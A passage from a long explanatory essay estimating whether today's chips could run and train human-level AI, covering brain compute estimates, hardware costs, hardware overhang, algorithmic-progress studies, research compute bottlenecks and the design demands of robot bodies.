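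Epoch AI lists the newer GB300 version of the rack at 20.7 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, so five racks could hold the 100 terabytes and read them many times a second. If the memory objection is correct, it rules out a gaming PC, but plenty of existing computers would still be sufficient.

Another objection is that graphics cards are inefficient at simulating sparse connections. A card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables with few zeros, but a table of the brain's connections is mostly zeros because most pairs of neurons aren't connected. One reader estimated that the card would have to process at least 10^15 entries, ten times the number of synapses, and process them all 100 times a second because it couldn't skip silent neurons. That comes to at least 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound.

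Byrnes replied that both objections assume a program with one simulated synapse for each real one. Some neuroscientists think the brain represents an idea by activating a random, sparse set of neurons, and a program could give the idea a serial number instead. He also thought a programmer might replace each of the cortex's small columns of about a hundred neurons with a single unit that does the same job. Programs already handled language, speech, images and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes.

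The reader who raised the sparsity objection argued that compact storage requires extra computation, not that the brain holds 100 terabytes of information. With a compressed description of a three-dimensional scene, a computer may have to use every stored number to work out one point, while a bulkier description lets it look up the few numbers it needs. The brain might use extra synapses to reduce computation in the same way.

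If so, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than a compact model does. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a piece of text and learn from it, and that the brain's language areas perform ten times as many operations during a comparable thought. By his critic's numbers, the two use about the same number of operations. Neither estimate shows the large advantage for the brain that the trade-off predicts.

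This comparison is shaky because GPT-3 wrote much less well than a competent adult. A third reader objected that Byrnes was assuming such models already store everything human language requires, and estimated that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. Extra synapses may make this possible, and Byrnes concedes something similar in his second correction. A finished program could then be compact even if the system that learned it had to be large.

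### Could existing computers train it?

The amount of computing needed for training depends on how the system learns. A newborn who becomes a competent engineer by age 20 has used 20 years of the brain's computing, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP if the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s. A gaming PC could do that much computing in 20 years, and a GB200 rack at peak speed could do it in four days.

Systems that learn as language models do might need far more computing for training. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If that means 300 million copies running at 10^14 FLOP/s each, the training would take about 10^30 FLOP. A data centre equal to 300,000 H100s would need a century to do this, and one equal to 1.5 million would need 20 years.

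Byrnes had no good explanation for why the two ratios differ by a factor of about 15 million, and remarked only that the algorithms are different. Nobody knows which ratio would apply to a general-intelligence algorithm, so existing computers may or may not be able to train one.

### What existing data centres already run

Byrnes's argument is about a program nobody has written, but some people think data centres already run a generally intelligent one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI says the model can fill in online forms, analyse scientific data, and install and test software on its own. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task.

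OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software around the model. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, the new result came from a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, but OpenAI compared it with results that older models achieved under less favourable conditions. MindStudio adds that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

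AI models do worse on tests of ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

If these systems count as general intelligence, existing data centres can already run it. Otherwise, the cause of their failures is still unclear. A model may fail at office work because it is too small, because its training taught it the wrong things, or because it can't keep learning on the job. Byrnes emphasises the last explanation. He thinks people's main advantage over AI is that they can figure out how to do things they didn't know how to do at first, and he expects that giving AI this ability will require new ideas.

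### How much of this fits on one card?

Models that fit on a gaming graphics card give a more direct test of what small computers can do. Epoch AI compared them with the best models of any size, using data up to August 2025, and found that one RTX 5090, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, which ran in data centres, had scored 75% in December 2024.

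Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Its data offer slight evidence of this. In mid-2025 the best small models scored 82% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 87% for the best large ones. The gap was wider on an index that combines several tests, at 53 points compared with 69.

Small models can also store less knowledge. At 4 bits each, 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, half of an RTX 5090's memory. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked as the most capable openly available model in May 2026, has about a trillion parameters and takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would need 16 such cards to hold it.

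The rest of the card's memory has to hold the model's record of the text it is working on. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6's record of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, even when compressed. Long tasks, such as work on a large program, can therefore leave a small card short of memory.

In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027, about 18 months after he spoke, a model running on one 32-gigabyte graphics card would match GLM 5.2, a large open model. He called this prediction conservative. GLM 5.2 was not at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity tests. If Osman's date is right, a model on one card would be about two years behind the best systems, longer than Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months.

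### What would a human-level machine cost per hour?

To price human-level hardware, AI Impacts assumed that a person earns very roughly $100 an hour and that a computer lasts about three years, or 26,280 hours. A computer that costs as much per hour as the person would therefore cost about $2.6 million. Using its communication-based estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, AI Impacts calculated that human-level hardware at that price must supply between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar.

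In 2017 it estimated cheap hardware at 0.03 to 3 × 10^10. The ranges overlapped, and it gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later.

Epoch AI estimated the price of an H100 at $25,000 in January 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, slightly better than the best figure in the 2017 range. The $2.6 million now buys about 105 H100s, or roughly 10^17 FLOP/s, well within AI Impacts' range for the brain.

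The price of one H100, spread over three years, is about 95 cents an hour. If matching the brain takes Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips would cost about a hundredth of the assumed wage. At 10^17, they would cost $95 an hour, almost the same as the wage. Electricity for 100 H100s, at 700 watts each and 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, adds only $7 an hour. The servers, network and building cost more. If they cost as much as the chips, the machine would cost about $2 an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s and $200 at 10^17.

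The calculation assumes that the computer does useful work day and night. If it did so for only 2,000 hours a year, as an office worker does, each of those hours would cost more than four times as much. Also, $100 an hour is a high wage in most of the world.

Memory could raise the cost of a single machine much further. Holding 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s, which would cost nearly $1,200 an hour for the chips alone. But those chips can do enough arithmetic to run 1,250 copies of the same program at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and the copies can share its stored numbers. Running them all together would bring the cost back down to about a dollar an hour per copy.

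The price of a given level of AI performance can also fall faster than the price of chips, because software improves too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on demanding tests has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year.

### How many copies could the world run?

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, including the equivalent of about 4 million in the last quarter of the year. The estimate covers the five main suppliers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026.

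Companies need perhaps three months to install what they buy, so suppose that all 40 million are running by the end of 2026. Suppose also that each performs 10^15 FLOP/s at peak and achieves a third of that, and that their owners stop all training and other work to run copies of one finished program, which share its stored numbers. The world's chips would then supply about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is enough for

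- 130 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each,
- 13 million copies at 10^15, or
- 130,000 copies at 10^17.

A copy that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, so 13 million copies would work as many hours as about 55 million people with full-time jobs.

The assumption that copies share storage matters a great deal. At about 80 gigabytes per H100 equivalent, the world's AI chips hold some 3 million terabytes. If every copy learned different things and needed 100 terabytes of its own, the chips would have room for only about 32,000 copies.

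Epoch AI's figures for an actual model, Kimi K2.6, allow a separate estimate. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with this model if each request contained about 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, which is closer to what an AI agent needs on a long task, output fell to 500 million tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second for each user, these chips could run between 14 million and 570 million conversations at once. Capacity for agents' work has since risen by a factor of 4.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026. But Kimi K2.6 is not a human-level worker, and a more capable model might need far more computing for each conversation.

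Running a million copies of a mind is also different from running one mind a million times faster. A program has to finish one step of a thought before it starts the next, and at each step it takes time to fetch numbers from memory and pass results between chips. One of Byrnes's critics argued that a thousand connected graphics cards might run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network at about human speed, and that more cards would add copies without making any of them faster.

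## If software or computing hardware stands still, how far can the other carry AI?

Software and computing hardware have improved at the same time, so the history of AI doesn't directly show what either could achieve alone. Two hypothetical cases help separate their effects. In the first, chips keep getting cheaper, but nobody finds the algorithms for human-level AI. In the second, the world's stock of chips stops growing, and researchers can make progress only by writing better software. Neither case involves robot bodies, so "hardware" in this section means computing hardware.

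### When the software comes late

Since the 1980s, several writers, including Moravec, have predicted human-level AI from the falling price of chips. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out their shared reasoning in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. These writers expect computers more powerful than a human brain to be cheap within a few decades. They think somebody will probably write the necessary software within about two decades of that, so human-level AI should exist before 2060.

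Critics usually dispute the claim that cheap computers will lead to the necessary software, as McCarthy did in his reply to Moravec. Sandberg (2010) partly agreed with them in *Why early singularities are softer*, which describes a talk he gave with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. (A "singularity" here is a burst of very rapid change set off by AI.) He wrote that faster chips had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software had often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not increased nearly as much.

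Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare discoveries that have to come one after another. Researchers must design an experiment, run it and see the result before they can plan the next, so extra people help only up to a point. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work.

How fast AI's power grows after it first reaches human level depends on whether software or hardware arrived last. If hardware came last, researchers already had the right algorithm but were waiting for a computer big enough to run it. The first human-level AI would then run on about the largest machine anyone can afford, leaving little computing power for a second copy. More copies, or faster ones, would require more chips, so AI's power would at first grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

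Now suppose the software comes last, and chips keep getting cheaper for years after a brain's worth of computing becomes affordable. If the price of computing halves every two years and the program arrives 20 years late, the money that would have run one copy at the start of that period will run about a thousand. The owners can start all the copies at once, or run fewer of them faster. If the copies are good at AI research, they can begin to improve their own software, and the change may be very abrupt.

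This second situation is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) contrasts it with a situation where the software arrives while it is still very expensive to run, so powerful AI stays rare for a time.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that software optimists should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. They found it hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and gradual. Sandberg thought the late, sudden change was the dangerous one, because few people would be prepared after decades of disappointing results, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever was first would gain so much that they would be tempted to skimp on safety. Slowing the improvement of chips would reduce the hardware overhang, but he doubted that anyone would want to.

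### Did the chips pile up?

In 2026, AI chips, memory and electricity are scarce, and companies already use the chips they have to train models and serve customers, so there is no large stock of idle chips for new software to run on. In the 2010 argument, human-level software arrives on one date, but AI software has arrived in stages. Each stage was useful enough for companies to buy chips to run it, so demand for chips rose along with the supply.

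An overhang can exist even when every chip is in use, though. AI Impacts' definition requires only that owners could switch their chips to the new program, and they would have a strong reason to switch if it earned more than the old ones. By the earlier estimates, the world's chips could then run at least tens of thousands of copies. Scarcity would matter mainly after the switch, because owners couldn't easily add more chips.

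The computing needed for training also weakens the argument. Shulman and Sandberg expected few copies at first if hardware came last, because the first system would use nearly all the computing its makers could afford. That holds if running the program takes more computing than training it. But if Karnofsky is even roughly right about how much more computing training takes, a company that could barely afford to train the system would own enough chips to run a vast number of copies as soon as training finished. There could then be a hardware overhang even if hardware were the last thing holding AI back.

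After that day, the number of copies can grow in two ways. Chip makers can supply more chips, or researchers can make the program need less computing power, so that the same chips run more copies. The second way needs no new factories, and it is why some researchers think AI could advance very quickly on existing hardware.

### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers measure software progress by comparing how much computing different methods need to reach the same level of performance. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to train a model to a certain score and a new one needs 10^19, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. A developer can then train the same model for a tenth of the cost, or spend the original amount on a better one. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of how quickly efficiency has improved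 in several fields.

| Task | Computing needed for the same result halved about every |
|---|---|
| Training image recognition (2012–2019) | 16 months |
| Running image recognition (2012–2017) | 15 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems that play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems that play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models (2012–2023) | 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 |

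The estimates for translation and games are rough and cover short periods. Eth and Davidson settled on about 6 months for language models because the 8-month figure leaves out improvements developers make after the main training. Software doesn't always improve like this. In a survey of algorithms, not only AI ones, close to half of the types had seen almost no gain in efficiency over several decades.

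The 8-month figure comes from Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, who compared 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Over about a decade, that rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. A model that needed 22,000 chips to train with the methods of 2012 would need only one with the methods of 2023. If software really improved that much independently of hardware, a halt in the supply of chips might not slow AI much.

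### Gains that depend on the size of the computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to predict text equally well. For example, they tested different ways of encoding word order and different procedures for adjusting the model's parameters. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

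They then included published estimates for changes they hadn't tested. Better data might contribute a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 2. The combined factor was about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as models get larger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at small sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as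 efficient as the LSTM.

Another such gain came from a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training text. Influential advice from 2020 favoured larger models with relatively little text, but a later study found that the two should grow together. Following the newer rule makes little difference to a small model but reduces the computing needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of about 3.7. The remaining inventions contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together with the transformer's gain, these factors come to about 3,360, and the transformer and the better rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, smaller inventions or errors in their extrapolation might explain why the result is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

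By contrast, for a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from chips over ten years.

Some of the measured "software" progress depended on companies buying more hardware, so it would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as companies trained larger models, even without improvements to the transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example in which a series of mixture-of-experts models share the same design, but each is trained with more computing than the last. Measured against the LSTM, their efficiency rises by 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at a factor of 2, which means no progress.

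But software could still improve if hardware stood still. A laboratory that can already train at 10^25 FLOP would get the full benefit at that scale from any new invention as important as the transformer. It would lose the further gains that come from training with more computing power, and it might miss some inventions altogether, because an idea that looks modest in a small test may become valuable only at a scale the laboratory can't reach.

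The figure of 352 is uncertain because it comes from experiments on models thousands of times smaller than those of 2023. A slightly different slope in those experiments would change it a great deal, and better settings for the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale up carefully, might narrow the gap. The ranking is more reliable, since the two scale-dependent inventions still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope by a quarter in either direction. The study also ends in 2023, before models that reason at length became common.

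### Splitting progress between software and chips

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent models and a different method. A single test is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09, and GPT-5 at its strongest setting 2.65. The best available model's score has risen by about 0.55 a year.

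Researchers separated the effect of software from that of computing by comparing models within families that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, only the amount of computing changes. On average, ten times as much training compute raised a model's capability by about 0.39 units. They attributed any improvement that computing didn't explain to software. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, faster than the earlier estimate for language models.

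These numbers allow a rough estimate of progress in both cases. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the best models has grown four- to fivefold a year. With software frozen, that growth would add about 0.25 units a year, a little under half the actual rate. With training compute frozen, better software would add about 0.3 units a year, and moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years instead of two and a half.

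These estimates are very uncertain. Depending on which family of models they used, Ho and colleagues estimated annual efficiency gains from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. For software alone, the range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on fixed compute could take two to ten years. They also had to assume that a software improvement is worth the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the 0.3 units is due to computing, and progress from software alone would be slower.

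Both studies describe progress made by human researchers whose laboratories kept buying chips for their experiments. Research would work differently if computing hardware stood still, and AI systems that can do research would also change it.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, usually by training models and comparing the results. Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every part of an AI researcher's job. A company could run many more of these systems than there are leading human researchers today, but if its stock of chips were fixed, it would have no more computing power for experiments. Whether the extra thinking would help depends on whether it can replace experiments.

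Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question with a research production function, an equation that relates progress to the inputs of research. In their version, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on how much effective research effort a laboratory puts in and on how hard new ideas have become to find. The effort, *F*, combines research computing, *K*, with researchers' labour, *L*. If both carry equal weight, the formula is

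*F* = [½ *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input can replace the other. If *K* and *L* both equal 1, effort *F* is also 1. When σ is 2, multiplying labour by 100 without adding any computing raises effort to about 30. When σ is ½, the same increase raises effort only to 1.98, and no amount of extra labour can raise it above 2. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

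Either result is plausible. A thoughtful researcher can design one small experiment to settle a question that would take a careless researcher ten large ones. But nobody can be certain an idea works without trying it, and Gundlach's results suggest that a small trial can be misleading.

If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu find that automated research on fixed chips could keep accelerating, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the lack of experiments eventually limits research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would keep speeding up. They consider this fairly implausible.

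They estimated σ from the spending of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with computing should buy much more of it per employee. In the simpler model, σ was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing would lead a laboratory to use about 28% more computing per employee.

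In the other model, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing. To learn about the next big model, researchers may need experiments nearly as big, so the computing needed for each experiment grows as models grow. With this change the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

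The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while near-full-size experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Laboratories bought far more computing as its price fell, which looks like easy substitution of computing for researchers. But they also devoted a growing share of their spending to computing as the price of experiments rose, so they probably can't easily do without it.

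Whitfill and Wu don't know which model is correct. The simpler one uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much computing each one used for research. According to a news report, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. They therefore assume a constant number of full-size experiments, although the second model is about that number, and they admit that its estimate "could be badly wrong". The same training figures also appear on both sides of their equation, so the close fit they report is no evidence for the model. Their staff counts include people who don't do research, and they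 estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

Eth and Davidson think a laboratory could work around the shortage with better algorithms, which also reduce the computation each experiment needs and so let the same chips run more experiments each year. Training a new AI model can take months, which is another obstacle, but they expect efficiency gains to shorten that too. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this workaround fails if the laboratory uses its better algorithms to build a more capable AI model. Experiments then have to grow with the AI model, so the same chips still provide the same number of full-size experiments. The workaround therefore depends on small experiments remaining informative as AI models improve.

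### Could software progress sustain itself?

Even if researchers get around the shortage of experiments, progress on fixed chips could still slow, because people make the easiest discoveries first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers whether AI researchers would improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. It summarises this in a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the automated workforce that the same chips can run, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but slows. Any acceleration would eventually end, because every task needs some minimum amount of computing.

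Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a model based only on *r* is inadequate because it treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

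In his model, software progress on fixed chips sustains itself only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the rest of the work still waits for people. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the company's automated researchers become more versatile but not more numerous.

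He compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research staff. He estimated that the computing AI needs for the same work falls about 2.5-fold each year, while staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of the logarithmic growth rates, 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. This is barely above the required threshold of 1, and the 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52.

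Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. To convert longer horizons into a share of research, he needed to know how much work consists of long tasks. On METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still required people. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the required 1, but the 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

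Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values for his inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the combinations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The more dependable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations.

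The efficiency figure depends heavily on how the dispute over scale is resolved. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of annual efficiency growth, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running models. The other three come from training, and one uses only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. That estimate is 0.09 a year in logarithmic terms, about a tenth of the others. Without it, the return would be about 1.26. If it were the only estimate, the return would be 0.1, and software progress on fixed chips would slow sharply.

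The low figure seems too low because it excludes the transformer, and a laboratory with a large fixed stock of chips could presumably benefit from another invention like it. The high figure includes gains that arrived because companies were buying more chips, so it seems to overstate what software can do alone. The average falls between them, but its closeness to 1 reflects Tadepalli's choice of weights as much as any measurement.

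The capability figure has its own weak points. Only 15 of the METR tasks he used took people longer than four hours, and those 15 determine his estimate of how much work lies in long tasks. He also needed an elasticity of substitution between research tasks, but no direct estimate exists, so he borrowed 0.61 from a model of the whole economy.

His model counts only the computing that runs automated researchers. It leaves out the computing for training new models and for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In one of his own alternatives, computing for experiments counts as a research input. Total inputs have then grown at about 1.15 a year, compared with 0.86 for staff alone, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.80, below the level needed for acceleration. He also leaves out AI that is better than any person at choosing what to research, which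 could make acceleration more likely.

Other estimates of the return to software research vary just as widely. Tadepalli lists central values from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Most estimates are near or above 1, but they are based on research done while chips were becoming more plentiful, so they may not hold if the supply stopped growing.

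In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback from better AI to still better AI is already strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. They trace each feedback loop and multiply the strengths of its links. For example, if better models speed up coding a great deal but faster coding hardly speeds up the discovery of algorithms, the loop as a whole is weak. A rough calculation suggests that the loops are "not currently strong enough", although they seem to be getting stronger.

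This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because his conditions describe where progress would eventually head as AI takes over more of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues are judging the present, when people still do much of it. They also consider a possibility that his model doesn't cover, which is that AI might become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. Rapid progress inside a laboratory would then lead to less general intelligence than the scores indicate.

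In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list shortages that could end an acceleration early, including data and computing for training, experiments and running models. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. AI companies could help measure this, and the paper lists figures for them to publish.

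## What must a general-purpose robot body have?

A program that does AI research can work entirely through a computer, but one that loads machines, cleans kitchens or helps patients out of bed also needs a robot body. A human-level body could do any physical job that an ordinary person can, in the same places and at no greater cost, if it had good enough software or a skilled remote operator. It would have to reach a high shelf and the floor, lift a full box, and button a shirt. It would also have to work a whole shift, last for years, and be safe among people who aren't paying attention to it.

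Some robots already do certain physical tasks faster than people. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a skilled worker at a Chinese bearing factory loads a part in about 15 seconds. Fixed robot arms can complete a cycle in as little as 10 seconds, but the factory's humanoid robots, Leju Robotics' Kuavo model, take 35 to 40 seconds.

A humanoid has to meet more demands than a fixed arm. A fixed arm stands on the floor, so its motors can be as heavy as they need to be. It runs on mains electricity, a conveyor can bring each part to the same place, and a fence can keep people away. A humanoid has to carry its own motors, battery and computer, find the part, and avoid hitting anyone. A humanoid can switch jobs more easily, though. Small factories that often change products still load many machines by hand because a fixed arm can't adapt directly to the new tools.

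Improving a robot body in one respect often makes it worse in another. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that industry analysts call dexterity, payload and cost an "impossible triangle". More joints need more motors, and stronger motors weigh and cost more. Engineers can build a machine that outperforms people on almost any single requirement, but nobody has built one that matches people on all the requirements together.

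### Motors, gears and giving way

Most robots move their joints with actuators, which are usually electric motors with gears. Suppose that a robot holds a 5-kilogram box 60 centimetres in front of its shoulder. The box puts a torque, or turning force, on the shoulder of

5 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.6 m ≈ 29 newton-metres.

If the arm weighs 4 kilograms and its weight is centred halfway along, it adds another 12 newton-metres to the torque needed at the shoulder. A stronger elbow motor would also be heavier, so the shoulder would need a stronger motor to hold it up, and then so would the hips and knees. Torque per kilogram therefore matters more than torque alone for a machine that carries its own motors.

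Small electric motors turn fast but produce little torque, and gears exchange speed for torque. With a gear ratio of 100, a motor that produces 0.5 newton-metres can give the joint up to 50 newton-metres, minus friction, at a hundredth of the speed. But anyone who pushes the arm has to spin the motor 100 times as fast as the joint turns. The motor's resistance to being sped up then feels 10,000 times (100 × 100) as great, so the arm seems heavy or even stuck.

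Gears also make it harder for a robot to sense what it is touching. In conventional industrial arms, friction and inertia in the gearboxes make the motor's current a poor measure of outside forces (Zhang and Deng, *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, 2026).

Muscles come in opposing pairs, which lets the nervous system set a joint's torque and its stiffness separately. If one muscle applies 30 newton-metres of torque to the elbow and the opposing one applies 10, the net torque is 20. If they apply 60 and 40, the net torque is still 20, but the elbow is harder to push aside.

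A robot's policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, usually outputs only target positions, 5 to 50 times a second, and doesn't directly set how hard the joints push. A controller in each joint, which updates more often than the policy, pushes harder the further the joint is from its target. If a table is a centimetre higher than the policy estimated, the hand presses down on it until something gives way or a safety limit stops the motor.

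For decades, some engineers have made robots more yielding by putting a spring between the motor and the joint. The spring reacts immediately, but its stiffness is fixed when the robot is built. Software can also control the motor's torque so that the joint behaves like a spring, and can change the stiffness during a movement. This works only if the joint can deliver the torque the software commands, which requires a torque sensor, a spring, or gears that an outside push can easily turn backwards. On an ordinary stiff arm, the controller can use a force sensor at the wrist to measure the contact, then move the target position away from it.

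A yielding body can also simplify the software's task. Zhang and Deng give the example of pushing a rod along a curved slot. A stiff robot needs an exact model of the curve, because any error presses the rod hard against the wall. A person pushes firmly along the slot and lets the hand give way sideways, so the walls guide the rod.

Springs can also make a robot faster and tougher. According to Pei, the fingers of the Awiwi hand, from the German aerospace centre DLR, moved more than five times as fast as the motors alone could drive them, and the hand survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer.

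### How many joints does a hand need?

A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. *RAPID Hand* (Wan, Bi and colleagues, 2025) puts the human hand at 20 to 22 degrees of freedom. Advertised figures for robot hands can be misleading, because some manufacturers count every joint and others count only the active ones, which the robot can move separately. One widely used hand has 12 joints but only 6 active degrees of freedom. It can close its fingers around a bottle, but it can't bend each finger joint independently to roll a pen between its fingertips.

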